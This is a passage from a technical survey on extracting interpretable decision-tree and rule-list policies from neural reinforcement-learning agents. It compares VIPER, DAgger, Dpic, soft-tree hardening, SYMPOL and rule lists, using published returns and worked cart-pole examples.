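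Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a human who supplied the correct steering for a racing game and a planning algorithm that supplied the actions for Super Mario Bros. They did not design the method for trees or neural teachers, but a neural teacher suits it better than a human does because it can label thousands of unfamiliar states in seconds.

The original DAgger algorithm also allows the teacher and student to share control. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this mixture as a safeguard for the early rounds, when the student may still be unreliable. VIPER omits the mixture because a crash in a simulator does no damage. The teacher plays the first round alone, and the student plays the rest.

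### VIPER's weights

VIPER adds one step to this loop. Before each fit, it draws a new training set from the pool, choosing each state with probability proportional to its Q-DAgger weight, V(s) − min Q(s,a). Suppose there are two actions, worth 10 and 9.8 in one state and 10 and 0 in another. The weights are 0.2 and 10, so VIPER draws the second state 50 times as often. If the pool contains 1,000 states of the first kind and 20 of the second, each kind makes up about half of the new training set, although the second kind was under 2% of the pool.

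This changes which action a leaf outputs. If a leaf contains nine states of the first kind, where the teacher pushes right, and one of the second kind, where it pushes left, DAgger's tree pushes right because the teacher does so in most of the states. In VIPER's training set, the total weights are 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 for "right" and 10 for "left", so the leaf pushes left. Its fidelity on these ten states drops from 90% to 10%, but the value lost drops from 10 to 1.8.

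A tree with unlimited leaves could get all ten states right, so the weights matter mainly for small trees. An implementation can also pass the weights directly to CART, which then adds up weights instead of counting states when it computes the Gini index. Bastani and colleagues resampled because it gives the same result on average and leaves CART unchanged.

### Teachers without action values

The weights require a Q-function. A deep Q-network, or DQN, provides one, because it learns action values and acts by choosing the highest. Policy-gradient methods, such as the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), instead train a network that outputs a probability for each action. For these teachers, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as a substitute:

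$$Q(s,a)=\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

This comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. The logarithm of the probability therefore equals the value plus a constant that is the same for every action in the state. The constant cancels when one action's log probability is subtracted from another's, so it does not affect the weight.

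A teacher that assigns probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gives a state the weight log(0.55/0.45) = 0.2. With probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the weight is 6.9. The weight measures how strongly the teacher prefers an action, which is not always how much return depends on that choice. Training can push a probability close to 1 even where the alternative would give almost the same return, and the state then gets a large weight.

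Other implementations use different formulas. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, write the weight as the mean action value minus the lowest. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) compares its own rule-based method with a version of VIPER that uses the margin between the teacher's two highest action scores. With two actions, all three formulas sample states in the same proportions. With three, they can disagree sharply:

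| Weight | Action values 10, 10, 0 | Action values 10, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest | 10 | 10 |
| Mean minus lowest | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Highest minus second highest | 0 | 10 |

In the second state, two of the three actions are disastrous, yet the mean-based weight is only half as large as in the first. The margin gives the first state no weight, even though one action there loses everything. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* states that its baseline is an approximation of VIPER. Results published under the name VIPER may therefore come from different algorithms, especially when the teacher is a PPO network.

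### Continuous actions

The weighting doesn't carry over to tasks such as half-cheetah, where the policy outputs torques. Finding the worst action in a state takes only a few comparisons when the agent chooses among six buttons, but six torques require a search over a six-dimensional range. The teacher's Q-function may also be unreliable at the extremes of that range, because a trained teacher seldom acts there.

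A more basic problem is that VIPER multiplies each state's weight by 1 if the student disagrees with the teacher and by 0 if it agrees. Two real-valued torques almost never match exactly, so the student would count as disagreeing almost everywhere, whether it was off by 0.001 or by the whole range. For continuous actions, Kohler and colleagues' 2024 method therefore uses plain DAgger with equal weights, and CART reduces the squared error between the student's output and the teacher's.

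### Does the weighting make trees smaller?

Bastani and colleagues tested the weighting on Atari Pong in 2018. They grew trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each return. The comparison follows, with leaf counts derived from the node counts.

| Return | VIPER | DAgger | Ratio of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (even with the opponent) | 31 nodes, 16 leaves | 127 nodes, 64 leaves | 4 |
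| 20 | 127 nodes, 64 leaves | 3,459 nodes, 1,730 leaves | 27 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 nodes, 385 leaves | 7,967 nodes, 3,984 leaves | 10 |

With 64 leaves, the largest size treated as readable here, VIPER's tree nearly always won the point, while DAgger's only drew with the opponent. The larger trees also took longer to analyse. Checking how much a state could change before the tree's action changed took 36 to 40 seconds on the DAgger tree that played perfectly and under 3 seconds on VIPER's.

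Kohler and colleagues (2024) did not find this advantage. Their method, INTERPRETER, runs either DAgger or the weighted version and converts the final tree into a short Python program. To test the effect of the weights, they trained trees both ways from the same PPO teacher on the original Atari Pong, using log π as the Q-function. Trees with the same number of nodes earned similar returns on average, with or without the weights. On classic control tasks, the weighted version was no better than plain DAgger even at reducing the weighted loss it was designed to reduce.

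They suggest three possible reasons. One is that the teacher did not supply well-estimated action values. This is plausible for Pong, where the values were only log-probabilities. The classic control tests also included DQN teachers, which do learn a Q-function, but some had not finished learning, so their values may also have been poor.

Another possible reason is that INTERPRETER's trees can use oblique tests, which compare the difference between two features with a threshold. The PPO teacher's decisions in Pong followed slanted boundaries, which such tests can reproduce with few leaves. If a small tree already copies most of the teacher's decisions, the weights have fewer errors to redistribute. The 2018 trees tested one feature at a time, although their inputs already included velocities, which INTERPRETER has to compute as the difference between two positions.

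Finally, Kohler and colleagues limited the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues limited depth. Under a depth limit, CART keeps splitting every branch until it reaches the limit or has no mixed groups left, even if the later splits achieve little. Under a leaf limit, it makes the most useful splits first and then stops. A depth limit would therefore enlarge DAgger's trees more than VIPER's, because VIPER's resampling can leave many low-weight states out of the training set, so CART has fewer mixed groups to split and stops sooner. This may explain some of the tenfold difference in 2018.

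The mean-based weight could be another reason. This version of Pong has six actions, and the formula gives a state less weight as more of its actions become disastrous.

The 2025 comparison by Kohler and colleagues supports the explanation based on action values. With DQN teachers on four object-centred Atari games and the original weight, V(s) − min Q(s,a), the weighted version outperformed plain DAgger. But the result pools trees with linear policies and small neural networks, and each method was repeated only five times, so it does not show how much the weights help a small tree. The weights are worth trying when the teacher has a well-trained Q-function, and they add little work. For a PPO teacher, the evidence gives no reason to expect smaller trees.

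### Charging each action its own cost

VIPER gives each state one weight and applies it to every wrong action there. Li and colleagues' method, Dpic, instead uses the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), to give each action its own cost. For example, a leaf might contain two states with three actions, valued at 10, 9 and 0 in the first state and 0, 9 and 10 in the second. VIPER never chooses the middle action for this leaf, because it is not the best action in either state. Dpic does choose it, because it loses a total of 2 points across the two states, while either of the others loses 10.

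Dpic derives its costs from the same identity that expresses the return gap as a sum of losses over the student's states. But it collects all its data from the teacher, assuming that a good copy will visit roughly the same states. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for small trees, so a second version adds a fixed penalty for each disagreement with the teacher. The table shows average returns on cart-pole for methods that learned only from the teacher's states. The teacher scored the maximum of 200.

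| Size limit | Cloning | VIPER weights | Dpic | Dpic with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175.7 | 171.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| 7 | 167.8 | 181.2 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
| 15 | 176.9 | 179.2 | 168.3 | 192.0 |
| 31 | 190.0 | 168.6 | 199.2 | 194.7 |
| 63 | 190.8 | 167.5 | 171.1 | 186.9 |

Li and colleagues call these sizes node numbers, but the sizes probably count only tests. Cloning scored 70.4 with a limit of 1, and a tree with a single leaf could not reach that score because it would always push the same way. If only tests count, a limit of 63 allows 64 leaves.

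The smallest trees perform badly when trained with the advantage alone, and adding the penalty improves them greatly. Across cart-pole, mountain car and acrobot, some version of Dpic had the highest return in 15 of 18 settings. That count makes the method look better than it is, because it compares four versions of Dpic with three alternatives, and Li and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by looking at the returns. The returns also rise and fall irregularly with tree size, which suggests that many of the differences are noise.

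The result is stronger in Pong, where Dpic used only the teacher's games and performed about as well as standard VIPER, while VIPER without the student's states scored −7.6. Dpic's tree also stayed closer to the teacher's usual states, at a statistical distance of 0.09 compared with 0.34 for standard VIPER. VIPER's tree won its games by playing somewhat differently from the teacher, which matters if the tree is supposed to explain the teacher's behaviour.

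Li and colleagues also tested these methods on two larger tasks with about 200 features each. In a driving simulator, the normalised return gap was 14% for cloning, 12% for VIPER's weights without student data and 6% for Dpic with the penalty. In a commercial fighting game, the gaps were 4%, 3% and −1%, in the same order. The spread in returns was much larger than these differences, so the ranking is tentative.

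*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) also combines the advantage with a cloning penalty and collects data from the teacher only once, but its student is a softmax regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the features. Gradient descent can optimize its objective because small changes in the weights change the student's action probabilities smoothly, which is not true of changes in a tree's thresholds.

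### Copying the action values

A student can also learn the teacher's Q-function and then choose the action with the highest predicted value. Jhunjhunwala, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained one tree per action to predict these values in *Improved Policy Extraction via Online Q-Value Distillation*. They found that trees could predict the values very accurately and still earn little reward. If two actions are worth 100 and 99, predictions of 99.4 and 99.5 are both close, but they put the actions in the wrong order.

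They observed that such mistakes in crucial states could be catastrophic. By the loss identity, one wrong choice between nearly equal actions loses little return if the teacher's values are accurate. A large loss would therefore have to come from inaccurate values or from repeated mistakes, which occur because a leaf makes the same mistake each time the student returns to it.

Their remedy adds a ranking loss, which penalises trees that order the actions differently from the teacher. At each stage, training creates several altered copies of a tree, scores them on prediction and ranking, and favours the best when choosing which to continue from. The tree's tests are oblique, each combining two features.

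On cart-pole, the resulting trees had 45 leaves and scored 200, compared with 194.85 for the teacher. Linear model U-trees, an earlier method for copying Q-values, needed 416 leaves to score 147.91. On mountain car, the new trees had 68 leaves and scored −141.65, compared with −130.32 for the teacher and −149.91 for U-trees with 453 leaves. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues took the older scores from published papers instead of rerunning the methods, and they did not compare returns with VIPER. They also reported no results for the trees without the ranking loss, so the oblique tests may account for much of the gain. A reader has to follow one path per action and compare the results, which takes more work than reading an action from a single leaf.

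### Several trees with a linear switch

*MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) keeps VIPER's loop and weights but replaces the single tree with a mixture of trees. A gating function computes a weighted sum of the features for each tree and uses the sums to set each tree's influence. In the "hard" version, the tree with the highest sum chooses the action alone.

The benefit is clearest in a grid where the agent should go left below the diagonal and right above it. VIPER's axis-aligned trees needed 9 nodes on a 5-by-5 grid and 21 on a 10-by-10 grid. The mixture needed one linear test and two single-leaf trees on every grid.

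On cart-pole, the best mixture also consisted of two single leaves, so the whole policy was one test on a weighted sum of all four features. It agreed with the teacher more than 99% of the time. VIPER's best tree had depth 6 and 97% fidelity. Both policies scored the maximum of 200. On lunar lander, the best hard mixture scored over 260 and the best VIPER tree about 215, while the teacher scored 190.90. Vasic and colleagues picked these winners from many trained models, which favours lucky scores, but when they reran the selected models, the mixtures mostly stayed ahead.

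VIPER's trees stopped improving by depth 20 on lunar lander, so more axis-aligned tests would not have closed the difference. The mixture used the same sampling and weights as VIPER but did better because its student could draw slanted boundaries. These boundaries make the policy harder to read, since each gating test can involve every feature. They also make it harder to check. Verifying a cart-pole property took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight.

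## Soft and differentiable trees, and the return lost when they are made hard

CART picks a tree's tests one at a time and never revisits them. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small changes to their weights, could adjust all the tests together, but it needs a model whose output changes smoothly as its parameters change. Soft trees meet this requirement and ordinary trees don't, because a soft tree's tests give probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers.

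Soft trees are hard to read, so researchers usually convert them into ordinary trees after training. This step, called hardening or discretisation, can reduce return by more than copying the teacher did.

### How a soft tree chooses an action

Each node i of a soft tree computes a weighted sum of the features x, adds a constant b called the bias, and passes the result through a sigmoid function:

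$$p_i(x)=\sigma\big(\beta(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for a sum of 0, close to 1 for a large positive sum and close to 0 for a large negative one, and β sets how steeply it rises in between. The result p is the probability of "yes" at that node, and 1 − p is the probability of "no". A leaf's weight P is the product of these probabilities along the path to it. Each leaf also holds its own probability for every action, and the policy is the weighted mix of all the leaves:

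$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_{\ell}P_\ell(x)\,\pi_\ell(a)$$

Here is a made-up soft tree of depth 2 for cart-pole, with β = 1 and no weight on the cart's position or velocity:

```
Root:         12 × angle + 4 × angular velocity
"no" child:    2 × angle + 5 × angular velocity - 1.5
"yes" child:   2 × angle + 5 × angular velocity + 1.5
```

The root is based on a hand-written cart-pole policy quoted in *CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020). The policy pushes right if 3 × angle + angular velocity is above 0, and left otherwise. The root multiplies that sum by 4.

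Suppose the angle is 0.05 and the angular velocity is 0.3. The root's sum is 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8, so the probability of "yes" there is 0.858. The sums at the children are 0.1 and 3.1, which give probabilities of 0.525 and 0.957.

| Leaf | Answers on the path | Weight of the leaf | Probability of "push right" in the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no, no | 0.142 × 0.475 = 0.07 | 0.1 |
| 2 | no, yes | 0.142 × 0.525 = 0.07 | 0.7 |
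| 3 | yes, no | 0.858 × 0.043 = 0.04 | 0.3 |
| 4 | yes, yes | 0.858 × 0.957 = 0.82 | 0.9 |

Multiplying the last two columns in each row and adding the products gives a probability of 0.81 for pushing right. A slight change in any weight or bias changes this probability slightly, which gradient descent requires.

The usual way of distilling a network into such a tree comes from *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017). Training moves each leaf's probabilities towards the teacher's, and each leaf counts in proportion to its weight. Frosst and Hinton found that some nodes got stuck sending almost every example down the same branch, because the sigmoid's gradient is close to zero there. They added a penalty that pushes each node to use both branches, and made it weaker for deeper nodes.

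### Why a soft tree is hard to read

In the cart-pole example, all four leaves contribute to every decision, so nobody can explain a decision by following one path. Using only the leaf with the greatest weight solves this problem. Frosst and Hinton found that averaging over all the leaves was only marginally more accurate, and they used the single leaf for the rest of their study.

The weighted sums are a bigger obstacle. Ding and colleagues count 823 parameters in a full soft tree of depth 6 for lunar lander. Each of its 63 internal nodes has eight weights and a bias, and each of its 64 leaves has four action probabilities. An ordinary tree of that depth has one feature and one threshold per internal node and one action per leaf, or 190 values in total.

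Frosst and Hinton mostly avoided this problem by working with images and displaying the weights at each node as a picture. At one node that separated 3s from 8s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the picture highlighted the two areas where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. Weights on a cart's velocity or a robot's joint angles don't form a picture. Frosst and Hinton's soft tree of depth 8 classified 96.76% of MNIST test images correctly, compared with 99.21% for its teacher and 94.45% for a soft tree trained without a teacher. These accuracies don't show how much return a soft policy would lose.

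Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) applied the method to reinforcement learning. They distilled a neural policy for the Mario AI benchmark, a platform game, into soft trees and inspected which inputs led to which actions. Dahlin and colleagues cite this work as a case where the trees performed worse than the neural policy.

### Hardening, step by step

Silva and colleagues convert a trained soft tree into an ordinary one as follows:

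1. At each node, keep the feature with the largest weight and drop the others.
2. Divide the bias by that weight to get a threshold for the feature.
3. Replace the sigmoid with a yes-or-no test against the threshold.
4. At each leaf, keep only the most probable action.

In the example, the root keeps the angle (12 against 4) and has no bias, so its test becomes "Is the pole angle above 0?" Both children keep the angular velocity, with thresholds of 1.5/5 = 0.3 and −1.5/5 = −0.3. The leaves become left, right, left and right. The result is the small cart-pole tree from the opening section.

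Both versions push right in the state above. If the pole still leans right by 0.05 but is swinging back at −0.25, the root's sum is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so the soft tree gives more weight to the "no" branch. Leaf 1 gets a weight of 0.56, and the probability of pushing right is 0.35, so the soft tree pushes left, as the hand-written rule does. The hard tree still pushes right, because the angle is above 0 and the angular velocity is above −0.3.

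The disagreement comes entirely from the dropped weights. The soft tree would still choose "left" if it used only the heaviest leaf, or if its sigmoids became yes-or-no tests on the full weighted sums. Training with a steeper sigmoid wouldn't help, because with β = 10 the soft tree's probability of pushing right falls from 0.35 to 0.11, further from the hard tree. A balanced pole swings back and forth, so its angle and angular velocity often have opposite signs, and a policy then needs to compare the two.

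The size of a weight is also a poor guide to a feature's importance, because it depends on the feature's units. If the angle were in degrees, its weight at the root would be 12/57.3, or about 0.2. The soft tree would behave as before, but hardening would keep the angular velocity instead of the angle.

A real example shows how badly a threshold can end up. In Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, an illustrated soft tree for cart-pole has this weighted sum at its root:

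$$-1.14\,(\text{position})-0.30\,(\text{velocity})+0.94\,(\text{angle})+0.11\,(\text{angular velocity})+0.99$$

The largest weight is 0.94, on the angle, so the threshold becomes −0.99/0.94 = −1.05 radians. If the inputs are in the task's own units, the test always gives "yes", because the episode ends once the pole tilts 0.21 radians, and half the tree becomes unreachable. The bias made sense only in combination with the other three weights, which the hard test drops.

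Choosing the weight with the largest absolute value would instead keep the cart's position, and the test would become whether the cart is left of 0.87. Silva et al. and Ding et al. both describe the rule as choosing the largest weight, and neither mentions absolute values. Taken literally, that rule skips any feature with a strongly negative weight.

### Returns before and after hardening

Silva and colleagues trained their soft trees directly on reward, with no teacher, so the difference between the soft and hard scores comes entirely from hardening. They used PPO, a policy-gradient method, because of a small theoretical test on a chain of four states where the best threshold was 2.5. Q-learning's updates settled at five different thresholds, only one of them correct. Policy-gradient updates settled only at about 2.47 from one starting state and about 2.53 from the other.

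Ding and colleagues used behavioural cloning on 10,000 episodes per task, which came from hand-written controllers instead of a neural teacher. Both studies used balanced trees, in which every path has the same number of tests.

| Study | Task | Leaves | Soft tree | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Cart-pole | 2 | 500 | 499.5 |
| Silva and colleagues | Lunar lander | 32 | 97.9 | −88 |
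| Silva and colleagues | Wildfire tracking | 32 | −32.0 | −36.4 |
| Silva and colleagues | StarCraft II mini-game | 8 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Ding and colleagues | Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 39.9 |
| Ding and colleagues | Cart-pole | 16 | 500 | 40.4 |
| Ding and colleagues | Lunar lander | 16 | 58.2 | −237.1 |
| Ding and colleagues | Lunar lander | 32 | 191.3 | −93.7 |
| Ding and colleagues | Lunar lander | 64 | 193.4 | −172.4 |
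| Ding and colleagues | Lunar lander | 128 | 194.2 | −233.4 |

On lunar lander, both studies found that hardening turned a decent policy into one with a negative score. Silva and colleagues' soft tree had outscored their neural network, which earned 87.7. There is no sign that extra depth improved the hardened trees. Between 32 and 128 leaves, the soft trees' returns barely changed while the hardened trees' returns fell, though the fall is uncertain because the spread between runs of the hardened trees was 62 to 122 points.

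The trees behind the two seemingly contradictory cart-pole results differed in size. Silva and colleagues tried trees with 2 to 32 leaves and reported the best, which on cart-pole had two leaves and therefore only one test for hardening to damage. Ding and colleagues' trees had at least three tests. They agreed with the controller in 94% of states before hardening and 50% afterwards, the same rate as choosing between the two actions at random.

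On wildfire tracking, dropping the other weights did little harm because tests on single features are enough for the task. Two simulated drones follow two fires that always spread from the southeast to the northwest, and the hardened policy only compares the distances north and west and moves in those directions. Silva and colleagues also hardened soft rule lists, which lost more return than the balanced trees did on cart-pole and in StarCraft.

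Ding and colleagues proposed cascading trees as a remedy. The first soft tree selects a few weighted sums of the raw features, and the second makes its decisions by testing those sums. After hardening, each test in the second tree uses a single sum, but that sum still combines all the raw features. On cart-pole, hardened cascading trees scored between 489 and 500, whereas ordinary soft trees dropped to about 40 when hardened. Both kinds were hardened in the same way, so the weighted sums probably account for most of the difference.

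They also make the policy harder to read, and they were not enough for lunar lander. The best cascading tree's return there fell from 199.5 to 7.1 when both parts were made hard. It scored 150.8 with only the second part hard and −14.2 with only the first part hard. The other three cascading designs ended with returns between −130 and −230.

Repeated training runs with identical settings also produced quite different trees. Ding and colleagues found that on lunar lander, the weights of two trees from repeated runs were more than half as far apart as those of a trained tree and a random one. They concluded that distilled soft trees are unsuitable for explaining the original agent. This matters less to someone who wants a readable policy to replace the agent, since any of the trees would do if its return were high enough.

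Researchers can avoid converting a soft tree to a hard one by fitting a hard tree from the start. Dahlin and colleagues trained soft and hard trees separately on the same recordings of a DQN teacher. On cart-pole, the smallest soft tree to score the maximum of 200 had depth 3 and 52 parameters, while a hard tree reached that score with three tests, or six parameters. On mountain car, the deeper hard trees matched the teacher, while the best soft tree, which had depth 5, scored slightly below the teacher. No soft tree completed the car-racing task.

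### Gradient descent on a hard tree

SYMPOL, Marton and colleagues' method, trains a tree by gradient descent but keeps it hard throughout. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every feature. It selects the feature with the highest score, subtracts that feature's threshold from its value, applies a sigmoid and rounds to 0 or 1. The policy that collects reward is therefore always an ordinary axis-aligned tree.

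Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the exact gradient would also be zero and could not guide training. SYMPOL instead uses a straight-through gradient, leaving out the rounding when it computes parameter updates. It treats the choice of the highest-scoring feature in the same way.

For example, suppose a node tests whether the angular velocity is above −0.3, and the angular velocity is −0.25. The difference is 0.05, so the sigmoid gives 0.512, which rounds to 1, or "yes". The sigmoid's slope there is about 0.25. If the "yes" branch led to less reward than expected, the update uses this slope to raise the threshold a little. The node's output stays "yes" until the threshold passes −0.25, then switches to "no".

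These sudden switches make training unstable, especially near the root, where one change can redirect most states to different leaves. Marton and colleagues therefore collect more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount, and increase the batch size at the same rate. They also keep a neural network as the critic, the part of PPO that estimates expected returns. The critic doesn't need to be readable, because the finished policy doesn't use it. When they made the critic a tree as well, the return on cart-pole fell from 500 to 136. With a fixed batch size, the return on lunar lander fell from −57 to −321.

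### How much return conversion loses

Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with a soft tree that was trained with PPO and then hardened, and with an ordinary tree distilled from a PPO network. In the soft tree, they replaced the usual sigmoid with a function that drives small weights to zero, which should make hardening less harmful. The table gives average test returns over five training runs with five episodes each, and the last row gives average tree sizes after redundant tests were removed.

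| Task | Network | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Soft tree | Hardened soft tree | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −97 | −75 | −77 | −205 | −80 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −197 | −150 | −124 | −221 | −57 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 95 | 97 | 96 | −4 | −10 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −310 | −1,343 | −323 |
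| Leaves | – | 31 | 146 | – | 9 | 26 |

Hardening the soft tree reduced return by 372 points on cart-pole and by more than 1,000 on Pendulum. It reduced return little on mountain car, but only because the soft tree had never learned the task. Distillation lost the most return on Pendulum and on lunar lander, where the depth-8 tree scored 391 points less than its network.

SYMPOL's trees were readable and had the highest or nearly the highest return of any ordinary tree on every task. Although SYMPOL avoids the conversion, it still scored 298 points less than the network on lunar lander. The soft tree did even worse, scoring −124. Ding and colleagues' soft trees had scored over 190 by cloning a good controller, so a soft tree can represent a good landing policy, and the low score in this study suggests that training failed.

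The leaf counts suggest another reason why hardening loses so much return. The soft trees had depths of 6 to 8, or 64 to 256 leaves. After hardening and pruning, they had nine leaves on average, and the mountain-car tree had a single test. Two soft nodes that give their largest weight to the same feature can still split states differently because of their other weights. Hardening keeps only that feature in each node, so one test often makes the other redundant.

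Silva and colleagues had found the opposite ranking of the two conversions. On cart-pole, their hardened tree scored 499.5, while a tree fitted to the best model's recorded actions scored 66.3. Tree size most likely explains the difference from Marton and colleagues' result, since hardening changed one test in Silva and colleagues' tree and up to 127 in Marton and colleagues' depth-7 tree.

The distilled trees in the table could probably have been better. Marton and colleagues describe their distillation method as a version of DAgger, but according to their appendix the trees learned from 25 recorded episodes of the network, which is behavioural cloning. Using VIPER instead made little difference on the three tasks with discrete actions, where its depth-8 trees scored 480, −75 and −169. VIPER doesn't apply to Pendulum. The distilled trees lost the most on that task, but Ringer and Tokic's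 tree came close to its teacher there.

On Pendulum, SYMPOL's trees had about 29 leaves and scored 928 points more than the depth-5 distilled trees, which had about 32. The extraction gap therefore accounts for at least 928 points of the distilled trees' loss.

### Measuring the loss as an effect size

Marton and colleagues summarise the loss with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the results. They treat values above 0.8 as large. Averaged over the five tasks, d was 3.1 for hardened soft trees, 3.4 for distilled trees of depth 5, 2.5 for those of depth 8 and −0.02 for SYMPOL.

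These values are a poor measure of lost return. On cart-pole, the depth-8 tree lost 24 points and the depth-5 tree lost 54, yet the depth-8 tree had the higher d (1.21 versus 0.63) because its results varied less. The comparison also uses the original model's validation score but the converted tree's test score. By this measure, SYMPOL fell from −9 to −57 on lunar lander, although it involves no conversion. SYMPOL's average is nearly zero because a value of −1.04 on mountain car cancels small losses elsewhere.

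### Other training algorithms and grid worlds

Marton and colleagues repeated the experiment with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a less stable training algorithm than PPO. The A2C network also scored 500 on cart-pole, but the depth-8 tree distilled from it scored only 223, compared with 476 for the tree distilled from the PPO network. On Pendulum, the A2C network scored −202 and its depth-8 tree −1,526, while the PPO network scored −191 and its tree −854. A network's return therefore doesn't show how easily a tree can copy the network. Marton and colleagues suggest that A2C's policies may be less settled, but did not test this.

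The experiments also included five small grid worlds, in which the features record what occupies each nearby square. Such features suit yes-or-no tests, and SYMPOL scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on all five, about the same as the network on four and better on the fifth. Hardening still greatly reduced the soft tree's return, from 0.84 to 0.26 in a small grid with lava and from 0.95 to 0.38 in a larger one.

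One of the grids shows the benefit of using the tree itself as the policy. The goal was always in the top right corner. Marton and colleagues read SYMPOL's tree and saw that it kept an empty square on the agent's left and avoided stepping into lava, but did not test for the goal. The agent was following a wall that happened to lead to the goal, and it got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. After they retrained it on random layouts, the new tree did test for the goal. With a converted tree, they could not have been sure that the original policy also followed the wall.

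### Growing a soft tree one node at a time

A balanced soft tree uses as many tests on easy states as on difficult ones. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control Through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) combines soft tests with CART's method of adding one split at a time. The teacher is a DQN that chooses among five power levels for a heat pump. It observes the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature, and its reward penalises discomfort and electricity costs.

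The method first trains the root on all the data by gradient descent and splits the data between the root's two branches. It then finds the leaf whose action probabilities differ most from the teacher's, replaces it with a new test, and trains that test only on the data that reach it. It repeats this step until the tree has the permitted number of tests. Earlier tests stay fixed, so later training can't change a test near the root and disrupt the nodes below it.

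Van Puyvelde and colleagues compared these asymmetric trees with balanced soft trees of 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests (4 to 32 leaves). They trained on two months of data and evaluated on 14 days. With enough tests, the asymmetric trees' average daily rewards came closer to the teacher's, and they needed fewer tests than the balanced trees to approach that level. The paper reports the results only as box plots, so the size of the return gap is uncertain.

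The method still hardens the tests after training, by keeping the largest weight at each node, and the study doesn't give separate returns for the trees before and after this step. Growing a tree this way might make hardening riskier, because each lower test has trained only on the states that the soft tests above sent to it. If hardening changes an upper test, some states will go down a branch that never trained on similar states.

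## Rule lists and rule sets as policies

An agent that follows a rule list checks the rules in order and takes the action of the first one that matches the current state. If none match, it takes a default action.

A rule set has no order, so it becomes a policy only once its designer adds a way to choose between rules that match the same state but prescribe different actions. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) introduced ECLAIRE, an extraction method that uses a majority vote among the matching rules. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) applied ECLAIRE to Atari agents but followed the matching rule with the highest confidence. The same rules can therefore produce policies with different returns.

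### Converting between trees and rules

Each path from the root of a tree to a leaf gives one rule, whose conditions are the tests along the path. The small cart-pole tree from the opening section has four leaves and becomes four rules:

```
if angle <= 0 and angular velocity <= 0.3:    push left
if angle <= 0 and angular velocity >  0.3:    push right
if angle >  0 and angular velocity <= -0.3:   push left
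if angle >  0 and angular velocity >  -0.3:   push right
```

Exactly one of these rules matches any state, so there are no conflicts and the order is irrelevant. An ordered list can be shorter, because a later rule applies only where the earlier ones have failed. This list gives the same policy:

```
if angle > 0 and angular velocity > -0.3:     push right
if angular velocity > 0.3:                    push right
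otherwise:                                    push left
```

A list with a single test in each rule also works here, but it needs one more line:

```
if angular velocity > 0.3:      push right
if angular velocity <= -0.3:    push left
if angle > 0:                   push right
otherwise:                      push left
```

This last list is equivalent to a one-sided tree, in which one answer to each test leads to a leaf and the other leads to the next test. A list of k single-test rules and a default forms such a tree with depth k and k + 1 leaves. Here the depth is 3, whereas the original tree had depth 2. The difference grows with size, and at 64 leaves a single-test list may require up to 63 tests, compared with six in a balanced tree.

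Flattening a tree into rules changes none of its actions, so it loses no return. The Python programs of Kohler and colleagues are distilled trees rewritten in a similar way, with redundant branches merged. Any return that a tree with L leaves achieves is therefore also available to a list of at most L rules, counting the default as a rule. Single-test lists, on the other hand, are a special kind of tree. For any number L, the best possible returns must follow this order:

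$$J(\text{best single-test list})\;\le\;J(\text{best tree with }L\text{ leaves})\;\le\;J(\text{best list with conditions of any length})$$

The representation gap of a list can thus be larger or smaller than that of a tree with the same number of leaves, depending on how many conditions each rule may have. However, rules with more conditions take longer to read. A full tree of depth 6 contains 63 tests, and flattening it into 64 rules repeats them as 384 conditions.

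### What single-test rules cannot express

A single-test rule assigns one action to every state on one side of a threshold, except those that earlier rules cover. A list of these rules can approximate a slanted boundary in steps, much as a tree does, but it fails when the meaning of one feature depends on another.

For example, in the wildfire task that Silva and colleagues used, each drone observes how far north and west each of two fires lies, and which fire is closer. Suppose the drone should fly north if the closer fire is to the north, and west otherwise. A tree can represent this policy with three tests and four leaves by first testing which fire is closer and then testing whether that fire is to the north.

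No single-test list can reproduce this policy. The position of fire 1 is irrelevant when fire 2 is closer, and knowing which fire is closer does not give the direction. Apart from special cases at the edges of the map, any first rule is wrong in some of the states it matches, and later rules never apply to those states. Two conditions per rule solve the problem:

```
if fire 1 is closer and lies to the north:    fly north
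if fire 2 is closer and lies to the north:    fly north
otherwise:                                    fly west
```

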